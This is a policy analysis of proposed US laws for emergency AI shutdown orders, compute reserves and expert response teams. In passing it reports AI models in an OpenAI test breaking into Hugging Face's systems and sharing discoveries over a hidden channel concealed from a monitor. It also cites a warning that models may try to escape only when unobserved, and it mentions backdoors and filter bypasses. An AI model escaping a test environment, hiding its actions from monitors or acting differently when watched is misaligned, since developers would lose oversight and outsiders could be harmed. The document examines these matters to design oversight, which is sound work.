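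The FRONTIER Act would let officials act in the virus case. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also create that risk by helping somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

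The word "imminent" adds less than it seems to. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm can be further off. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could present such a risk today. Judges may try to give the word its ordinary meaning, but they usually start from the statutory definition. If Congress wants the power to cover only urgent dangers, it should require that the harm be likely to occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

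### What an order could require and how long it could last

Orders under the Kill Switch Act affect a running system and its users. The company must keep the model's weights and activity records, warn operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Homeland Security must then verify that it has, for example by inspecting the site. The records would help investigators learn what went wrong, and the warning would give a hospital that uses the model some chance to switch to a substitute. The department must also consider whether its shutdown rules could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to plan for moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no similar protection for people who rely on a model.

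The FRONTIER Act gives officials more precise tools in exchange. They could stop a model's development, restrict one use or one group of users, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. An order normally extends to modified versions of the restricted model and to new models trained largely on its answers, so that a developer can't get around it by releasing a slightly altered version.

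The difference in duration is even larger. The Commerce Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't repeat it unless the facts are materially different. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take about four full findings. The Secretary must also lift an order as soon as the danger has passed, and respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted.

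An order under the Kill Switch Act continues until Homeland Security withdraws it or a court strikes it down. An official who had shut down a dangerous model would have little reason to take responsibility for turning it back on, so an order without an end date could outlast the emergency by years. Judge proposed financial guarantees that expire on a fixed date to prevent the same problem, and the FRONTIER Act follows this approach.

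### Reasons, hearings and fines

In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single company. A shutdown order has to single out a company, so protection against favouritism or revenge must come instead from written reasons and outside review.

The Kill Switch Act offers quick but weak review. A company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and must obey it while waiting. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision and no test for the judges to apply. The department must report each order to Congress, also with no deadline.

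The FRONTIER Act sets out a fuller procedure. Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary must normally tell the developer about the problem and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. Every order must describe the danger, any possible fix, and what would end the restrictions. At a hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Congress receives a copy of the order within three days.

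The Act's weakness is its provision for judicial review. Judges may not review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. If the provisional order lapses without a final one, the text gives courts no opportunity to decide whether it was justified. The Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An official could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days on weak evidence, let the order expire, and never have to defend it before a judge. By comparison, a judge's temporary restraining order normally lasts only 14 days.

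The technical evidence for an order could also be thin. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has already published methods for one. A provisional order doesn't require an assessment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, then gives that official a long list of regulations to write. A department without enough specialists might never publish the methods, so its orders would need no formal assessment.

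Fines under either bill would be noticeable but not ruinous. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine would cost it about 15% of its daily revenue for each day of defiance, and the FRONTIER Act's about 7%. Prison under the FRONTIER Act would probably worry executives more. The Kill Switch Act also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore avoid any fine. The exception makes sense for late paperwork but should not apply to emergency orders.

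Both bills fail to address two matters that caused trouble in the financial crisis. Their shutdown clauses don't state whether a company or its customers can claim compensation for an order that turns out to be a mistake. The clauses also don't require officials to record why they decided not to issue an order, so a dispute like the one over Lehman Brothers could again depend on reasons officials gave afterwards.

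### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in is a difficult case for the Kill Switch Act because it happened during tests. An event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the Act requires it to take place in a controlled environment.

Homeland Security would argue that the exclusion ended when the models reached the internet, because an environment they could leave was no longer controlled. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a planned test, and that the term "other structured testing" is undefined and doesn't require control. The department has the better argument. Congress would presumably exclude tests because they are supposed to be harmless to outsiders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But the wording is loose enough that lawyers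 could argue over it at length during an emergency.

Even if the exclusion did not apply, officials would have to say which kind of incident had occurred. Nobody died, and OpenAI and Hugging Face have not reported damage near $100 million. The hidden channel that the models used to share discoveries looks like concealment from a monitoring tool. Loss of control is less certain, because the Act defines it by the system's goal. If the models attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test, they were using forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them. The definition includes getting around safety restrictions, but only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal. The definition would be simpler if it covered any system that went beyond the access its operator had allowed, whatever its goal.

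An emergency order would not have achieved much by then, since OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. The exclusion would have mattered more for reporting. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. If the forbidden internet access that one OpenAI team noticed in late May had counted as an incident, the company would have had to report it to Homeland Security by about mid-June, a month before the alert. A report might also have forced OpenAI's managers to connect the early warning with the outage they handled in July. But if the exclusion covered everything that started as a test, OpenAI would not have had to report the access at all.

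The FRONTIER Act avoids this argument because its emergency power covers development and internal use and has no exception for testing. The difficulty would have been showing that the danger was large enough, since the Commerce Secretary would have had to conclude that the models created a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A preliminary conclusion was possible in July, because models that could break into one company's systems without permission might be able to break into others. A final finding would have required evidence about what else the models could do.

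*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the FRONTIER Act's stronger powers depend on this high standard. The incidents that developers must report are less extreme and include theft of a model's weights, loss of control and some kinds of deception, even if nobody was hurt. The essay also warns that a developer's reports can fall because it has trained a model not to attempt an escape, or because it has accidentally taught the model to try only when nobody is watching, and that the two look the same from outside.

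### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

The export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The Kill Switch Act would have given officials no power to act, because nothing in the published account resembles a covered incident. Outside researchers had bypassed a filter, but the models had not resisted anyone or caused measurable harm. The FRONTIER Act might have given officials that power, and its deadlines can be compared with the actual dates.

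| Day | Date | What the FRONTIER Act would have required or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | Order takes effect, with written reasons if Anthropic had no chance to respond first |
| 3 | 15 June | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
| 18 | 30 June | The day the government actually lifted the remaining controls |
| 30 | 12 July | Decision due if Anthropic had asked for a hearing at once |
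| 40 | 22 July | Decision due if Anthropic had waited until the last day |
| 45 | 27 July | Provisional order expires at the latest |

The restrictions could therefore have begun and ended before the department gave Anthropic a decision, and before any court could consider an ordinary legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, would have been worse off than it was under export law. It could not have asked for a hearing, which the FRONTIER Act offers only to developers, and no judge could have taken its case while the order was provisional.

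Anthropic would still have been treated better. The Commerce Secretary would have had to describe the danger in the order, along with any better filter that could remove it. The order could have allowed Fable 5 back as soon as that filter was working. Members of Congress would have known the preliminary reasons by 15 June. As it was, four of them wrote to the Secretary on 18 June to ask for the reasons.

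It is less clear whether the order would have met the Act's standard. Anthropic argued in its defence that other AI models could find the same software flaws. The Act counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate clause, which excludes information people can already get elsewhere, does not count other AI models as a source, so each side would have had a clause to rely on. Congress should decide whether to judge a model's danger by what it can do or by what it adds to models already on the market. The second test is fairer to a developer whose rivals sell something equivalent, but if several models were equally dangerous, it could exempt all of them because none adds anything to the others.

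The FRONTIER Act is also supposed to stop officials from improvising. Section 8 would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But this limit depends on the ground officials state. The June letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. An official who gave that reason again could argue that export law still applied. Anthropic would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. To rule out a repeat, Congress would have to state how section 8 relates to export law.

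### The proposals since September

In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) relays from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a model before its release is closer to bank supervision than to emergency lending. It could prevent some crises, but officials would still need a way to deal with a model already in use.

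Anthropic took its own draft to lawmakers in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would limit government action to cases of imminent and catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics complained that it let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. If its threshold resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, they have misunderstood it. That Act's figure of 50 people measures the harm officials fear, so they can act before anyone is hurt. The critics have a stronger case on smaller dangers, because if the law limited all government action to catastrophes, officials could do nothing about a model likely to kill 30 people.

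Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader was shaping the rules to its own advantage.

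The objection has some force against permanent duties such as testing and evaluation, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is weaker against an emergency power, which costs a developer little until officials use it, and the Kill Switch Act exempts smaller companies altogether. Anthropic has a clearer interest in the emergency clauses, because it lost two products for nearly three weeks in June and a high threshold for using the power would make that less likely to happen again. Lawmakers should therefore scrutinize the clauses that restrain the government most closely, although the published facts of the June order suggest that some restraint is justified.

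Two more proposals appeared in November, neither with a detailed trigger. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and states that states could adopt stronger rules. The day before, California's governor had released recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January.

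Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that terms like "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret them under pressure. It recommends that companies write down observable warning signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Legislators could put such signs in a statute.

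Bureau of AI also describes an updated FRONTIER Act. The new version would create a proper Office of AI Security, which responds to the complaint about the single line in the July text. It would also add penalties for near misses and extend incident reporting to deception by models and to critical infrastructure. It would set a minimum standard for state laws, whereas the July text barred states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The July text did not mention state shutdown powers, so California could probably have adopted one under it. A developer might then have faced federal and state orders with different conditions for ending them.

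### A past event or a predicted danger

A trigger based on harm is the easiest to defend in court, but it can come too late for a fast-moving attack. Suppose an attack does $1 million of damage in its first hour, and the total doubles every hour after that. It passes $100 million in the eighth hour and $1 billion in the eleventh. If the law allowed an order at $100 million, officials would have about three hours to act before the damage was ten times worse. In practice they would probably have no time at all, because adding up economic damage takes weeks.

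A trigger based on predicted danger lets officials act before a crisis starts, but people can reasonably disagree about the prediction. In June, Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Courts will usually defer to officials on such decisions, and under the FRONTIER Act a court might not rule until the model has been offline for weeks.

The most useful parts of the Kill Switch Act lie between these two. When a system hides its actions from a monitor or interferes with a shutdown, investigators can often check what happened in the company's records, and most of the harm may still be avoidable. An escape from a test environment and the theft of a model's weights belong on the same list. Any of these events should be enough for a short, narrow order. A longer or broader order should require the written finding of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act.

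Officials need less evidence for a short order because a mistake costs less. Suppose a model might cause $50 billion of harm in the coming weeks, and suspending it costs its users and developer $45 million a day. A 45-day suspension costs about $2 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 4%. A three-day suspension costs $135 million. If three days are enough for specialists to find out whether the danger is real, that suspension is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.3%. Real figures would be much less certain, and three days may not be enough, but the difference is large enough to justify two standards of evidence.

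A list of events has two weaknesses. Companies have a reason not to look for events that could lead to a shutdown, so the law would need penalties for failing to monitor and report. A list also misses dangers that come with no event, such as a model that explains how to make a virus when asked. Officials still need the power to act on a prediction in those cases, and the developer needs access to a judge much sooner than the July text allows. Congress could let a court suspend a provisional order after 14 days unless the Commerce Secretary showed it good evidence of the danger. In the June case, that rule could have put Anthropic before a judge on 26 June, the day the government began to ease the restrictions.

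## Reserving compute for an emergency

Reserved compute is the closest AI counterpart to emergency lending because it gives people something they lack, whereas an emergency order takes a model away from its users. Central banks lend during a panic because sound borrowers cannot get cash anywhere else. Likewise, a reserve of AI chips is worth paying for only if defenders could not rent chips once an emergency began.

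Anyone trying to rent compute for an emergency in early 2026 would have struggled. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange chip rentals, reports that by March it was almost impossible to rent Nvidia's main AI chips for any length of time. When the firm looked for 64 of the older models, half the providers it asked had none left. Like frightened depositors hoarding cash, customers on short-term contracts would not give up their chips, and providers rushed to buy hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply again.

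By November, however, the market had a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A defender might therefore find chips easily in one month and none in another, and a wave of attacks would send many defenders looking at once. Governments can't control whether chips will be scarce when a crisis comes, but while supply is plentiful they can buy the right to use some later.

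### What defenders would do with the chips

Defenders need a lot of computing power to find and fix software flaws during a wave of attacks, because they have to search large amounts of code and test each repair. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the most capable models are powerful tools for this when combined with trusted access, quick decisions about which flaws matter most, and an effective repair process.

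Investigating a single incident takes far fewer chips. Hugging Face analysed its July break-in within hours on machines it controlled. If eight chips can run one copy of a capable open-weight model, a reserve of 10,000 chips could give 1,250 victims a copy each.

Keeping essential services running after a model disappears requires the most compute. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over half of US federal agencies are adopting AI agents, systems that act without a person directing each step, and that agents already handle complex tasks in banking, telecommunications and healthcare. A single long-term deal between an AI developer and a chip provider can cover 24,000 to 48,000 chips, by SemiAnalysis' figures, so a reserve of 10,000 chips could not replace a leading model for everybody, but it might support hospitals and payment systems.

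Urgent biomedical research, such as screening possible drugs in a pandemic, can usually wait a few days for chips but may need them for months. It also has the best-documented precedent of any use.

### The supercomputers of 2020

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium pooled supercomputers from governments, universities and companies. By its own count, it supported 114 projects with equipment that included 49,800 graphics chips. According to DCD, a trade publication, the consortium began when the head of IBM Research called the White House to ask how his company could help. The founders quickly agreed that projects must be urgent and have scientific merit, and that nobody would pay.

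The White House announced the consortium on 22 March 2020 (Thomas, 2021, *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year*). Within its first week, the consortium had a working procedure for allocating computer time. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a government plan based on the experience, attributes this speed partly to the National Science Foundation's existing tools for managing and reviewing research proposals.

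The consortium's capacity grew more slowly. It started at 330 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported at least 485 in July, and Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020) reported 600 in November. In theory, around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match the November total for the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need.

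Researchers used the consortium's computers to study the virus's structure and spread, look for treatments, simulate air flow and forecast hospital demand. The National Science and Technology Council calls the consortium effective, but does not estimate how much it sped up the research or how many patients the results helped. The episode is good evidence that governments and companies can pool computers quickly, but much weaker evidence of a medical benefit.

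Users did not pay for the capacity, but other scientific projects had to wait while the machines ran COVID-19 research, and staff took on the extra work. The consortium also had no formal agreements on confidentiality or intellectual property, so it could support only research that everybody was free to publish. That would rule out much of the work in an AI crisis, which would involve companies' private records and unfixed software flaws. NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a short presentation, recommends having data, sharing agreements and software in place beforehand.

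### A reserve that is still a plan

The 2021 plan proposed a permanent version of the consortium. A small office would write the rules for opening and closing the reserve, sign agreements with computer owners and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. Agencies would buy about 20% more capacity than they needed and use it for ordinary work in quiet times. In return, they would hand over a much larger share of their machines in an emergency.

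Three years later, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". In the discussion exercise, held in August 2024, 20 experts worked through a natural gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They did not discuss an AI crisis as a scenario. The participants concluded that agencies lacked the legal authority to take part in the reserve, and that the government should settle this before a crisis. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office for the reserve. The office's latest listed activity is a workshop in March 2025.

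No government is publicly known to hold a compute reserve designed for AI crises, but some own or fund AI chips for other purposes. The US National AI Research Resource has offered computer time to researchers as a pilot since January 2024. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, and the country's AI Security Institute has priority access to the network for its own research. Governments could probably divert these machines in a crisis, but that would take computer time away from the scientists using them.

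### Three ways to hold chips in reserve

A government can keep its own chips idle, pay a commercial provider for priority access, or rely on a legal power to move emergency work to the front of the queue.

The cost of idle chips is the easiest to estimate. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At $2 to $3 an hour, roughly what an H100 has cost to rent in 2026, reserving them would cost $175 million to $263 million a year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices of $2.95 for the H100 on 28 November and $10.85 for the much newer B300. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, though the two sources measure prices differently.

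The table assumes that rent is a fair guide to the cost of owning a chip, and that a provider would sell a priority claim for 10% of the full rent. The last column shows what the government would pay on top of the fee under a priority contract if it used all the chips for 30 days.

| Price per chip-hour | 10,000 chips kept idle for a year | Priority fee for a year | 30 days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
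| $2.00 | $175 million | $18 million | $14 million |
| $2.95 (H100, November 2026) | $258 million | $26 million | $21 million |
| $10.85 (B300, November 2026) | $950 million | $95 million | $78 million |

At $2.95 an hour, a priority contract with one 30-day emergency costs about $47 million, less than a fifth of the cost of idle chips. The contract is cheaper unless emergencies total more than about 330 days a year. If the provider charged double for emergency hours to compensate the customers it interrupted, the break-even point would fall to about 165 days. With a 50% fee, the contract would still be cheaper in a year with one month-long emergency.

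The true fee depends on how many customers will accept interruption. A company training a model might accept it for a modest discount, since it can save its progress and resume a week later, but a company answering customers' questions cannot wait. When the market is as tight as it was in March 2026, providers may refuse to sell priority at any reasonable price, so a government should sign a contract for several years while chips are plentiful.

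Idle stock is also easy to neglect, as the United States discovered in 2020. Its Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies had released about 85 million N95 respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million, around a third of 1% of the 3.5 billion that health officials thought a severe pandemic could require in a year. The New York Times reported that more than 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were also unavailable, after a maintenance contract had lapsed. Idle chips would lose value even faster than ventilators do. The agencies' plan to run ordinary work on their extra chips would at least show quickly which machines had broken.

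The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a more encouraging precedent, and the National Science and Technology Council names it as a model. US airlines promise to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency, and in return they get access to government business in peacetime. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 airliners to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. A government that already rents a lot of cloud computing could make emergency priority a condition of its ordinary contracts and might pay little or nothing extra for it.

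A legal power to put government orders first costs almost nothing until officials use it. The Defense Production Act already gives the US government this power for defence orders, though it still has to pay for the chips. Using the power would also hurt the customers who lose their place, and some of them could be hospitals. Officials would have to work out during the emergency which customers they could safely interrupt, whereas a contract settles that beforehand.

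A mixture is probably best. Suppose a government keeps 500 chips ready with approved models already loaded and buys priority on another 9,500 at the assumed 10% fee. At $2.95 an hour, the ready chips cost about $13 million a year and the fee about $25 million. An office and software to connect the machines would add $2 million each, by the 2021 plan's estimates. The total is about $42 million a year before any emergency use, a sixth of the cost of keeping all 10,000 chips idle. The government could still use queue-jumping powers if a crisis required more computing than the contracts covered. The reserve should also use several providers in different places, since an attack or power failure could disable the machines it depends on.

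### Project Glasswing

Companies have already supplied something close to a reserve for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held back general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it (Kertai and Castro, 2026, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*).

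Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. CSIS warns that if defenders keep relying mainly on procedures that run at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can develop and install patches.

More computing power would not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a model finds 200 real flaws a week and the maintainers can check and repair 50. Doubling the chips used for searching would make the backlog grow by 350 flaws a week instead of 150. Chips can also help write and test repairs, but somebody has to decide that a repair is safe, and somebody else has to install it. CSIS also notes that the field has few technical experts and that almost all of them work for private companies. In a wave of attacks, a reserve's managers should therefore give repairs priority over new searches.

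Kertai and Castro want Congress to spend a one-time $500 million on matching credits for work that uses leading models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems. At $2.95 an hour, that sum would rent about 19,000 H100 chips for a year, not counting matching money. Letting recipients spend part of it on engineers would be better. Buying credits for a model also differs from renting chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents and the price of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for a model, moved in opposite directions this year. A credit is simpler for a small organisation because the provider runs the machines, but it is worthless if that provider's model has failed.

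Private supply also depends on government permission. For two weeks, the American export order of June 2026 denied Mythos 5, a later model, to the defenders who had been using it. A public reserve would need a legal exemption for defensive work and at least one model that its managers could run on their own machines, even if that model was somewhat less capable.

### Bagehot's rule applied to chips

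Bagehot advised lending freely to sound borrowers, on good collateral and at a high rate. Managers of a compute reserve would have to turn this advice into rules on who may apply, what they pay and how they prove they need help.

For compute, the test of soundness becomes whether an applicant can use the chips. Under the 2021 plan, applicants would show that they are ready to start, what effect the work could have, and what equipment it needs. In an attack wave, the managers should rank applicants by how many other people their work protects, so a volunteer repairing software that runs on millions of machines would come before a retailer checking its own website. Under the plan, users would also be expected to publish their data and code. For work on software flaws, publication would need to be delayed, because revealing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

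The high rate is harder to copy. A bank or technology company that could have bought its own backup should pay more than the market price, so that it uses the reserve only when it has to. But chip providers often leave their advertised prices unchanged for long periods and run out of chips. Suppose the advertised price is $3 an hour and the reserve charges $4.50. If customers are bidding $6 for the few chips left elsewhere, the reserve is cheaper and companies will try it first. Its managers should therefore set the price above recent bids for short-term rental. Hospitals and volunteer programmers should pay nothing, since a high price would mostly stop work that benefits other people.

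Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act required borrowers to show that they could not get adequate credit elsewhere. When the government asked for comments on the computing reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise similarly suggested that the reserve concentrate on resources people could not otherwise obtain. Written refusals from two or three providers would be enough to show that an applicant could not get compute elsewhere, and in a sold-out market the applicant could collect them quickly. Essential services should register in advance and skip this step.

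Most emergency compute can't be lent the way a central bank lends money. The bank gets its money back and can lend it again, but an hour of computing is gone once somebody has used it, and there is no collateral to seize. Some reserves of physical goods do work like loans. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government lent 9.8 million barrels of oil to refineries, which later returned the oil with extra barrels as a premium. A cloud company that had lost a data centre could do the same with a compute reserve, borrowing 1,000 chips for a week and providing 1,100 for a week the following year. But a user such as a hospital has no chips to return, so the government has to budget for most emergency use as spending.

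Refusing unsound applicants could also do more harm in an AI crisis than Bagehot expected among banks. A town's water utility with no security engineers would count as unsound, because it could do nothing with a thousand chips. Refusing it would leave its customers exposed and might give attackers a way into other networks. The managers should instead assign its case to specialists who already have the machines, an approved model and permission to see the utility's data.

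## Assembling response teams at home and across borders

The specialists who would handle the water utility's case need security clearances, their employers' permission and some practice together before an attack starts. Central banks have an advantage in preparing for emergencies because examiners inspect banks between crises and know many of the firms that might ask for a loan. A government has to arrange in advance to borrow AI specialists from the companies that employ most of them.

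### What the team has to do

A response team first has to confirm that an incident is real, since an early sign may be a software fault or an authorised test. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI knew what it had told its models to do, and Hugging Face had the record of what the attacker did on its servers. A team that both companies trusted could have compared those instructions with the record.

The team then advises whoever can issue an emergency order. Officials need to know what the order would stop, who depends on the system and how sure the specialists are. A rough probability is more useful than a yes or no. In the earlier example, a three-day suspension was worthwhile above a 0.3% chance of harm, and a 45-day suspension only above 4%. A team that could tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance would therefore give officials enough information to choose between them.

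The developer's own engineers will do most of the containment, because they know the system best. Outsiders can help by contacting cloud providers and tracing accounts the system has opened elsewhere. The team may also need a contact in the armed forces. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that wanted to stop every copy of a dangerous model might therefore need the Pentagon's consent to stop some of them.

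Meanwhile, the team has to warn other possible victims and preserve the evidence. These jobs can conflict with containment. A thief may learn from a public warning that investigators have noticed the theft, and switching off a machine can erase the record of what it was doing. The team should agree beforehand on who settles such conflicts.

### Why hiring takes months

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025 by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks. It outlines seven crisis scenarios that could plausibly occur within two to five years. In one, a hostile group uses a leading model to speed up cyberattacks. In others, an AI agent spreads across networks, or a defence system misidentifies something and sets off an accidental military escalation. Another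 involves someone remotely triggering a backdoor, a hidden weakness planted in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.

These crises call for different kinds of expertise, which the study sorts into eight groups, including model testing, hardware and data forensics. Hiring hundreds of specialists permanently at private-sector salaries would cost too much, and federal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. The study identifies three promising ways to bring them in temporarily, each with a serious drawback.

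| Route | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular agency employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Fewer limits on what the person may do | No way to share the cost, so many experts would take a large pay cut |

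Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models began and ended within 18 days, so an expert who applied on the first day would not have been cleared before it ended.

Some experts could not join at all, because many clearances are open only to US citizens, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts working in America. Rules on past drug use discourage others. Conflict-of-interest rules may require an engineer to sell her shares in an AI company before serving for just a few weeks. Those rules are useful because she might be advising on an order against her own employer or its main competitor. But letting her explain how a system works, without any say in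 whether to shut it down, would ease the problem.

Employers are another obstacle, because they need their specialists most during a crisis, when the government wants to borrow them. Several agencies may also compete for the same few people. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also identifies pay caps, slow hiring and rules that force people to sell investments as obstacles. It recommends that Congress create a part-time reserve of technologists and a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts.

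### A reserve of people already cleared

The most comprehensive remedy in the LawAI study is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. Like military reservists, they would be paid for their service, and their regular jobs would be protected. The study suggests placing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the government's standards institute, NIST. As a cheaper addition, agencies could keep outside firms on retainer under contracts that they can activate at once.

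A reserve needs more people than one might expect. Suppose it has three people in each of the eight specialties, and each person has a 60% chance of being free when called. The chance that a particular specialty has nobody free is only about 6%, but the chance that at least one of the eight has nobody free is about 41%. With six people in each specialty, the latter chance falls to about 3%. The real odds would be worse, because an attack on several AI companies would keep all their employees busy at once. Each specialty should therefore include people from universities and nonprofit laboratories as well as companies.

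Training 48 reservists for ten days a year at $1,500 a day would cost $720,000 in pay. Clearances, exercises and a small office would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the roughly $42 million a year for the mixed reserve of chips described earlier. Keeping people on call costs much less than keeping chips in reserve, even though people are scarcer, because they have other work between emergencies.

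Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, 120 days to "initiate efforts" towards an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts. That period ended in early October. The memorandum required only that the office start, and set no size, budget or date for a working reserve. It also defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term again or makes anyone responsible for it. The definition fits some crises poorly, including the break-in at Hugging Face by AI models. It covers AI systems that perform worse or lose data, including through malfunctions and attacks, but those models were performing well.

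### The SI Force and the government institutes

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a system that escapes control, a foreign power that steals a model's weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They found gaps in early detection and response planning. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found the government still trying to catch up. CNAS expected voluntary information-sharing by developers to become insufficient, and called for regular exercises, better links between agencies and companies, and a way to review incidents afterwards.

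The nearest thing to a national coordinator since then is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), the other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management head Scott Kupor. Kupor's office is also responsible for the reserve of experts. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff.

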